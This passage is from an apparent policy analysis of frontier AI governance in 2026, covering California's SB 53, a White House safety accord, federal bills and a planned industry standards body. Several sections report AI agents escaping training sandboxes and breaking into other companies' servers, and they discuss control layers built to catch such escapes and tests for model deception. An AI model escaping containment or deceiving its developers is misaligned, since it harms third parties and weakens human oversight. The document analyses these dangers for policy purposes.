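Bauer-Kahan's complaint that the definition of an incident is too narrow is hard to answer. The best defence of the narrow definition is the Frontier Model Forum's argument that a broad one would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. That is a reason to exclude small mishaps, but break-ins at other companies and thefts of model weights are not trivial and would produce few reports.

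The Act's update procedure won't solve this. By January 2027 the state's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes needed to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover "critical safety incident", so the Legislature would have to take up that definition itself.

Critics also think SB 53 is too lenient on companies. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. The size of the fines supports this view. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and the leading developers earn far more. The EU can fine companies 3% of turnover. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but California's penalties do not apply to them.

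Supporters can reply that the limit on fines applies to each violation, so repeated failures would cost more. They can also reply that SB 53 leaves other laws intact, and Bonta's lawsuit shows why those laws matter. Illinois raises its penalties after the first violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Even so, a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident will probably worry much more about publicity than about a fine of this size.

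It is also unclear whether the offices can use the reports they receive. In *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, Maginative asked whether Cal OES, an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, would know what to do with a report about a deceptive AI system. California has begun to hire people who might, including Michael Chen, one of the writers of the Carnegie study. New York will charge large developers a share of its new office's costs, which gives the office steadier funding for specialists.

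Expert staff would still have no power under SB 53 to stop a dangerous model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that any national version of the law would need emergency powers, because transparency alone may be too slow when a catastrophe is imminent. California's officials can read a report, alert other agencies and ask a judge for help, but the company decides whether to switch the model off unless Newsom's proposed kill switch becomes law.

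Companies' lawyers complain more about having to follow several laws at once. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging "patchwork" of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine reply that the three laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since developers operate in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's view seems closer to the truth for incident reports, because a company can meet the shortest deadline everywhere and send much the same facts to each state. That is a small burden for a business with $500 million in revenue. The patchwork would become a real problem if New York's new office and California's agencies wrote conflicting safety rules.

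SB 53 already allows for a single national reporting system. If a federal reporting standard is at least as strict as California's, Cal OES can accept compliance with it instead, and companies would then not have to report separately to the state. Snow told the Assembly in August that the federal government had not yet provided a nationwide framework for catastrophic AI risks.

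## The White House accord of September 2026 and the bills in Congress

California's law leaves room for a national reporting standard, but President Trump thinks AI companies should police themselves. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a one-page list of promises. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding".

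Four of the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The others are xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, which also trains models. The Forum's two remaining members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign, and it is unclear why. Microsoft signed a British voluntary pledge in December, so it evidently does not object to such pledges in general. The absence of the two companies leaves a sizeable gap, because both train their own models and sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services.

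### How the four commitments would work

*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) includes much of the accord's text, which describes "four layers of controls and audits". Suppose a model in training finds a gap in its sandbox and tries to log in to another company's server.

In this example, the company's internal controls should catch the login, perhaps with a program that blocks it and alerts an engineer. The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Because this promise covers training, it applies to unreleased models, whereas it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act does. The signatories also promised to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that Mascellino connects with the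 break-ins Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

Under the accord, an internal team has to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The team might stage a harmless escape to see whether the alert reaches a person who can stop the run. That person's judgement matters as much as the alert, since OpenAI's staff had an alert before the Hugging Face break-in but let the test continue. Companies must "empower" the team, but they can decide whether it may halt a training run.

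An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The auditor could read the logs, interview engineers and repeat the staged escape. But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If its policy gave engineers three days to review an alert, and they always met that limit, the auditor could report that the controls were operating as intended, even if a model had been running on someone else's server for those three days.

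Finally, a committee of independent directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. If managers ignored an auditor's findings, the auditor could take them to the directors. The directors' power would depend on who controls the board. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who opposed him.

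American public companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee. The law also requires the companies to publish the audited accounts, and a public body inspects the audit firms, but the accord has no equivalent of either.

### What the government would learn

Under the accord, no information goes to the government. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly with one another to update their safety standards. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed half of all staged escapes, the accord would not give any official the right to know.

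Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump defended this approach by telling reporters it is very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models. But British and American government testers already examine them by agreement, and Trump himself invited developers in his June order to give officials early access. The companies could have promised to send those officials a copy of each audit with little extra effort.

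Officials do meet the companies through the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, which is named after the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". On 3 December 2026, it met all six signatories to discuss how they would carry out the accord.

They also discussed whether recent discoveries by AI companies threatened the cryptography that protects private data. The White House said afterwards that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. So the Force can talk to the companies about a specific technical danger, and Clayton's position gives him access to intelligence that could help. But officials can only ask about dangers they already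 suspect, and the accord does not require a company that has found a new one to raise it.

Members of Congress have begun to press the Force for action. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton asking for strong security standards for autonomous agents and faster use of AI in cyber defence.

One of the Force's vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating two of the signatories. This could give the accord some legal weight, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers and has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might make the same argument against a company that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one. But Duball observed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out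 the FTC.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. At the 3 December meeting, the companies agreed to the dates in the table. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) took them from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
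| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

The companies gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor, which is very little time for a job that requires access to their most valuable secrets. OpenAI could arguably meet the deadline with the outside assessors it admitted in November. A company with no such assessors might sign a contract in December before deciding what the auditor may see.

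The dates are also in an odd order. Each company will have an auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committees should meet by the day those standards are due, so they may have little to review except plans at their first meetings.

The companies have set no date for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first findings in 2028 and still meet every deadline. It also doesn't have to publish the findings. The roadmap is the only item the companies agreed to announce, and it will describe controls they intend to build.

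LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which seems more accurate because Duball found no enforcement mechanism in September and the December statement set no penalties.

Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028, so the accord should bring auditors into the companies about a year earlier. The earlier start would be useful if the first audits show which tests work. However, the accord has no equivalent of the Illinois rules on access and publication.

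### How well companies kept earlier promises

The companies made similar promises to the previous administration. In July 2023, seven of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Others, including Nvidia and Apple, joined later, bringing the total to 16 companies.

The 2023 pledges were broader than the 2026 accord. Besides testing their models, the companies promised to invest in protection against hackers and disloyal insiders, and to let outsiders find and report flaws, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. They also promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities and limitations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists adversarial test results among the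 things they would report.

Most importantly for governments, the companies promised in 2023 to work towards sharing information with them about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The 2026 accord contains no such promise, even though the dangers had become much more serious by then.

In 2025, researchers checked how well the 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They scored each company on 30 indicators, all specific enough to judge from the company's public actions. The six highest scorers were the Forum's six members, each with at least 60%. Companies that had signed early also tended to do better than those that signed later. The Forum's members are also among the richest developers and had made most of the commitments first, so the scores don't show that joining the Forum makes a company more reliable.

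The companies did worst on protecting model weights. According to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, this promise mattered because officials had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, and the government had already briefed the companies on the threat. Yet the 16 companies averaged only 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

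A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could count only public actions and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. But the public could not tell whether such a company had kept its promise or ignored it. The accord will create the same problem if the companies keep their audits private.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had scores among the six best, which is somewhat encouraging. The other two companies in the top six, Amazon and Microsoft, have not signed the accord. xAI has no score because it did not sign the 2023 commitments.

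The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies, including xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in the weeks before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. The frameworks varied a lot, and each company still judged its own compliance. But anyone could see which companies had published one, and California later made publication a legal requirement.

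The accord could follow the same path. Its text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The roadmaps due in December would help if they were specific enough for outsiders to check, because a legislature could then require what the companies had shown they could do.

Britain obtained the latest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, in December 2026. King Charles III had invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes relations between Britain and America, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles include keeping AI systems under human control and making them "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they bind anyone. They are a weaker promise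 than the accord or the Seoul commitments, because even a company that wanted to comply would struggle to turn them into a particular test or report.

### Support and criticism

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, says the accord is in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

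The best practical argument for the accord is its speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing, while Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the September meeting that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and that consensus on legislation was "elusive". Companies can also revise their controls as models change, without waiting for a new law.

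The signatories disagree about how much they have achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start", but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read this as declaring "mission accomplished". If the White House agrees with Sacks, it will have little reason to turn the promises into law.

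Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks is strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. He argued that the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. The accord does nothing about the race. A signatory that delays a model because its auditor has found a problem loses customers to a rival with a more lenient auditor, and only the signatory's directors will know the reason for the delay.

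Public opinion is on the critics' side. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. The donation is a good reason to want someone other than the White House to judge whether OpenAI keeps its promises, though it doesn't prove that the company bought lenient terms.

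### The three federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to replace promises with law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so companies would still have to report to California, New York and Illinois.

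| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Testing | Evaluations set up through the Commerce regulator | Evaluations set up through the Commerce regulator | The same, plus government evaluators inside companies |
| Power over models | Government can block dangerous models | Advanced models need approval before release | Government can block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

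Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the bills. Even in its revised form, it sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could stop a dangerous model, but without such standards a developer would know less in advance about what counts as dangerous and could challenge a refusal as arbitrary.

In August, *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) called the bill a meaningful step forward, but warned that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and "contemporaneous records", which a company makes as events happen rather than afterwards. The logs that revealed the Medicare breach to OpenAI are an example. A federal law that gave the regulator a right to read such logs would produce better evidence than any summary a company wrote for officials.

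Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. The company would have to disclose enough to win approval, so officials would learn about a dangerous ability before customers could use it. The Act would also give companies a decision they could challenge in court, which they can hardly do with an informal request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. Review would delay releases, especially if the regulator had too few staff to review models as fast as companies build them. It would also come too late to stop an agent from escaping during training, as several did in 2026.

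The SAFE AI Act addresses that problem more directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Like the inspectors at American nuclear plants, they could see events without waiting for a report. If the law allowed it, an evaluator who learned of an alert could call the victim of a break-in the same day. Companies would reasonably want strict confidentiality rules, since an evaluator who knew a great deal about one company could later join a rival.

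The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is close to what Pascal wants. Victims now have to rely on older laws. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in accuse OpenAI of violating California's law on unauthorised computer access and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in September that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A clear rule would remove some of that uncertainty and give developers a financial reason to invest in containment, regardless of their auditors' views. But it could also discourage a company from telling a victim about a break-in that the victim had not noticed, unless the law also penalised failure to disclose it.

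Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, and by then the best public models would be several generations newer. The accord's promises could be useful in the meantime if companies keep them.

The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, so a regulator there might face pressure to approve a model expected to earn a lot abroad. In an open letter to Congress in December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed a standalone AI regulator instead. His plan would also require companies to disclose safety information.

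None of the three is law, and any that members have introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the prospects for new versions. But Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

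## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the accord's signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also planning a private body to write safety standards for frontier AI. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI has confirmed that the three are working on a standards body, but nearly all the details come from unnamed sources. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched it.

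They originally wanted a body under federal supervision. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### The chief executives' plans

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that all three companies published proposals for federal AI governance in June 2026. By mid-July each company's leader had also set out a plan, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three plans. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international forum, similar to the UN's nuclear watchdog, that would certify companies and countries. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind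 preferred a body modeled on FINRA.

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes how his proposed standards body would work. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception, and might update its tests every quarter. It would eventually write secret tests of its own, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would need to pass them to deploy a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew serious enough.

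Hassabis wanted a majority of the board to be independent and hoped the body would be running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree in public, both praised the proposal.

### The draft order that stalled

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to take part. According to Thomas, Bloomberg reported days after Hassabis published his essay that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC. Officials also circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the leading developers. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft.

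The draft had reportedly stalled by 28 August, when *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the White House as still working out its policy. Mark Zuckerberg had raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call to Trump during the week of 17 August, according to a Politico report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. In early September the administration was still considering two options, a FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one Hollywood's trade association runs for films.

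Accounts differ on why the order failed. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's later reporting, attributes the failure to opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Other accounts mention only a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since the two men may have strengthened officials' existing doubts.

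李 reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

### What OpenAI confirmed and what sources added

News of the companies' private talks came out in mid-September. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, traced them to Hassabis's essay. On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that grew out of his proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, also confirmed that the talks covered a joint standards body, according to *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”*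 (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's name, functions and possible leaders come from that article's unnamed sources. Later articles mostly repeat it, so they add little confirmation.

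Secondhand accounts differ on whether the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. 财联社 reports that they had. 李 reports only that the working group had discussed him, along with others such as the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and had not formally contacted everyone on its list. The safer conclusion is that the companies were considering him.

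The group had also discussed two possible scientific advisers: Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Both know a great deal about testing models. But SAFA may certify organisations like METR, so Barnes would need to stay out of any decision about METR itself.

### What SAFA would do

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify independent auditors, and specify how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made.

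In February, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members had not agreed on how much help to an attacker counts as "significant". Common testing standards would help with this problem. If SAFA set one definition and one way of running each test, an official could compare two companies' results directly. The Forum could in principle do this itself, but it has to satisfy all six of its members, and the head of one member, Meta, opposed the federal version of the plan. That may be why the three companies want a new organisation.

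The rules on incidents could matter more to governments, but it is unclear who would receive the reports. If companies reported only to SAFA, officials would still depend on an industry body to pass them on. A rule requiring companies to promptly tell both the victim and the victim's government would be much more useful, since OpenAI's procedure sets no deadline for telling either.

Demand for auditors should grow quickly because of the accord's December deadline and the Illinois law. The accord sets no qualifications for these auditors. By vetting them, SAFA could keep companies from choosing a friendly firm that has never examined a frontier model. However, the companies would pay both the auditor and the body that approves auditors. SAFA will also probably start too late to vet the first ones.

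### What the companies have not settled

The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already tests some models, but according to 李, several members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex ones and wanted to add further tests. The group had not decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

A sensible division of testing between government and SAFA would depend partly on who has access to classified information. Government testers can use it to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, and a private body normally can't. SAFA would be better suited to testing whether a model deceives its developers or escapes from a sandbox. Those tests require skilled engineers and a lot of computing power but usually no security clearance.

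Membership is also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Hassabis's original framework could have covered frontier models from any country, open or closed. Excluding open models would leave a serious gap, because nobody can recall them after release.

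Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company outside the group, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Two days before OpenAI's confirmation, he wrote that the dispute was over who writes the rules and who gets to take part. Thomas also sees a risk in letting established companies set the boundary, because the boundary determines who pays to comply and who votes. He would leave that decision to a government supervisor, which SAFA would not have.

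The planned authority's enforcement powers were still undefined in late September, when *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarised the reports. The comparison with FINRA is weakest on this point.

### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and licenses people who work in the industry, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

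FINRA's authority comes from federal law, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association. In practice, that association is FINRA. The SEC has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them on its own initiative. If a firm breaks a rule, FINRA can fine it, suspend it or expel it. A firm that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, whether it was expelled or resigned, so it can't escape a penalty by resigning.

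| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Undecided, and no law would compel a company to join |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None planned |
| Approval of rules | SEC approves most changes and can rewrite rules | No outside approval reported |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | Undecided |
| Checks on members | Examines firms and monitors trading | Would support outside tests; may also test models itself |
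| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Undefined |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | None reported |

Suppose SAFA required its members to report any break-in by a model within three days, and a member kept one secret for two months. SAFA could fine the company if the membership contract allowed it, as sports leagues fine their clubs. But the company could leave SAFA instead of paying. It would lose its certification and suffer some embarrassment, but it would go on selling the same model to the same customers.

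SAFA can't fix this by writing stricter rules. Thomas explains that under the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional principle, a self-regulatory organisation's rules cannot take legal effect without government approval. Courts have applied similar reasoning to penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Because the companies gave up government oversight, SAFA's rules cannot bind anyone who does not agree to them.

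A supervisor also gives an industry body a reason to keep writing rules. Thomas points out that an unsupervised body would serve its own interests best by writing one adequate set of rules and then stopping. He wants the supervisor to be able to request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the body's answer is inadequate. The nearest equivalent for SAFA is the threat that the new Congress will legislate, which is real but vague.

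FINRA has critics, including some on the right. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) suggests the model may suit AI, but notes that an earlier Examiner article called such bodies opaque and unaccountable. SAFA would exercise less power than FINRA, but with even less outside supervision.

### What could stand in for legal powers

Government purchasing could put some of the missing pressure on developers. Thomas suggests that the executive branch buy AI only from developers that follow the industry body's standards, once CAISI has approved them. He also thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. Neither step would need a new statute, but both would again rely on the government, and a purchasing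 rule would not constrain a company willing to give up federal contracts.

California's SB 53 might help without any new law or order, because it makes promises in a large developer's safety framework enforceable. If a company wrote in its framework that it would meet SAFA's testing standards, the state's Attorney General could sue if it didn't. The company could still remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

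Insurers could make certification worth paying for. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed what became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for safety. Insurers that covered damage by AI agents could likewise charge uncertified developers more or refuse to cover them. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been few claims for break-ins by AI agents. The richest developers, which build the models that matter most, might also go without insurance and cover their own losses.

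Legal safe harbours would reward companies for complying. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies that follow recognised cybersecurity standards a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. A legislature could give developers that meet SAFA's standards a similar defence, but it would attract them only if they expected to lose in court without it. The liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act would make such a defence much more attractive.

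A safe harbour could also do harm if SAFA's standards were weak. The three companies would have written the standards they must meet to use the defence, and the victim of a break-in could lose a case against a developer that had met them. A legislature could reduce this danger by having CAISI approve the standards first and by denying the defence to any company that hid an incident.

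## The case for and against private coordination in place of regulation

The companies planning SAFA do not describe self-regulation as the ideal way to govern frontier AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for federal law, says that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards and restrict access to the most dangerous models.

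Most supporters therefore defend private coordination as the best option while there is little law. Their opponents worry that it will delay the law.

### What companies can do better than governments

Trump favours self-regulation, as does Londono of the Cato Institute, with some reservations. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue more narrowly in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that voluntary initiatives can apply companies' expertise and money to new risks. They draw on aviation and nuclear power, and also make recommendations for national regulators.

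Expertise is a good reason to involve the companies. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, explains that few people understand industries like nuclear power well enough to inspect them, and that governments often can't match private salaries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up to inspect one another's plants, pays industry salaries. Governments can also recruit capable testers, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done, but they have to compete for them with some of the richest companies in the world.

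Companies can also act quickly. The nuclear industry founded INPO in December 1979, the same year a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. But INPO took a few more years to establish its own inspections, and did not gain real authority over its members until 1988. SAFA could likewise start operating in early 2027 and still be years from being able to discipline OpenAI or Google.

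People may also speak more openly to their peers than to an official who can fine them, as the Frontier Model Forum argues. INPO gives a similar reason for its own secrecy in its part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026. INPO says plant staff talk frankly to inspectors because they trust the inspectors to use the information privately and constructively. It also expects its members to keep its documents out of lawsuits.

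A private body can work across borders without waiting for a treaty. The chemical industry's safety programme, Responsible Care, operates in 53 countries. INPO runs a regional centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators that serves plants in several countries, including China, Romania and South Africa. But INPO reports that increasingly complex US export controls have reduced what it can share abroad. A similar body for AI would probably have the same difficulty, especially with Chinese developers.

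The last argument is that legislatures are stuck. CSET thinks comprehensive regulation may be years away and wants the government to build on what companies already do. It points out that writing best practices also reveals which rules would work. For example, the process may show that no company can make its models as resistant to jailbreaks as a legislator would like. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) similarly says that self-regulation is likely to help build the infrastructure for formal rules, but probably won't be enough on its own for frontier models.

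### The objections and their best replies

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reported. The most obvious reason is that a company loses revenue when it delays a model for safety reasons, while other people bear much of the harm if it releases the model too soon. Supporters of self-regulation can reply that companies have a selfish reason to restrain each other, because a disaster at one would damage them all. That is a good reply for disasters, but companies that are hurt by each other's failures also have a shared interest in keeping the smaller ones quiet.

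Some companies will never join an industry association, and members can leave. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that companies can get many of an association's collective benefits without joining. If SAFA made the public trust AI more, a developer outside it would also gain customers, without paying for audits. Customers and insurers could counter this by insisting on membership. A hospital that bought AI only from certified developers would give others a reason to join, although a developer with a cheaper or better model might still find enough buyers.

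Critics also doubt that a private body can discipline its members. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three difficulties. The companies with the worst records may join to improve their image (adverse selection), members may sign up to the rules without doing the work (moral hazard), and other companies may benefit from efforts they did not share (free riding). Defenders of self-regulation answer that embarrassment in front of other chief executives can be a real punishment. The nuclear and chemical industries provide evidence on both sides.

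The rules could also shut out rivals, as Aidan Gomez of Cohere fears. An audit that costs Google almost nothing relative to its revenue might ruin a developer with 50 employees. SAFA's founders could respond by covering only the most capable models. OpenAI likewise says it wants federal law to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". But a small newcomer with a very capable model might threaten the leaders, and a capability threshold would not exempt it. A public agency that approved the rules and subsidised small companies' audits would be a better safeguard.

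Supporters value the frankness of private coordination, but that frankness depends on secrecy. INPO does not publish its grades for power plants, so people who live near a plant can't find out how inspectors rated it. A private body can argue that it keeps routine findings confidential and passes serious ones to a regulator, as INPO does, but this defense only works if such a regulator exists. CSET sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive information about AI, because people outside government could then respond to it.

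The most serious objection is that a voluntary scheme can take the place of a law that would have worked better. *Changing Business as Usual* gives the example of American electric utilities, which opposed regulation of coal ash, the toxic residue from their power stations, and offered a voluntary "Action Plan" instead. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held off on regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

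Supporters can point out that voluntary promises sometimes lead to law, as the promise to publish safety frameworks did in California. Legislators can make this more likely by setting a date when a legal duty will begin unless the industry has met a specific target. The White House accord has no such date, and the companies' plans for SAFA do not appear to include one.

### An invented example with six companies

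A simple example shows why companies might willingly share jailbreaks but keep incidents to themselves. Suppose that when one of six companies tells the others about a jailbreak, it loses 4 in staff time and competitive advantage and saves each of the other five 2. A company that reports an incident loses 12 through bad publicity and possible lawsuits, while each rival learns something worth 1 and the public gains 30.

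| | Sharing a jailbreak | Reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | 4 | 12 |
| Benefit to each of the five rivals | 2 | 1 |
| Benefit to the public | Not counted | 30 |
| Result for each company if all six do it once | 5 × 2 − 4 = 6 | 5 × 1 − 12 = −7 |
| Net gain to society from each act | 10 − 4 = 6 | 35 − 12 = 23 |

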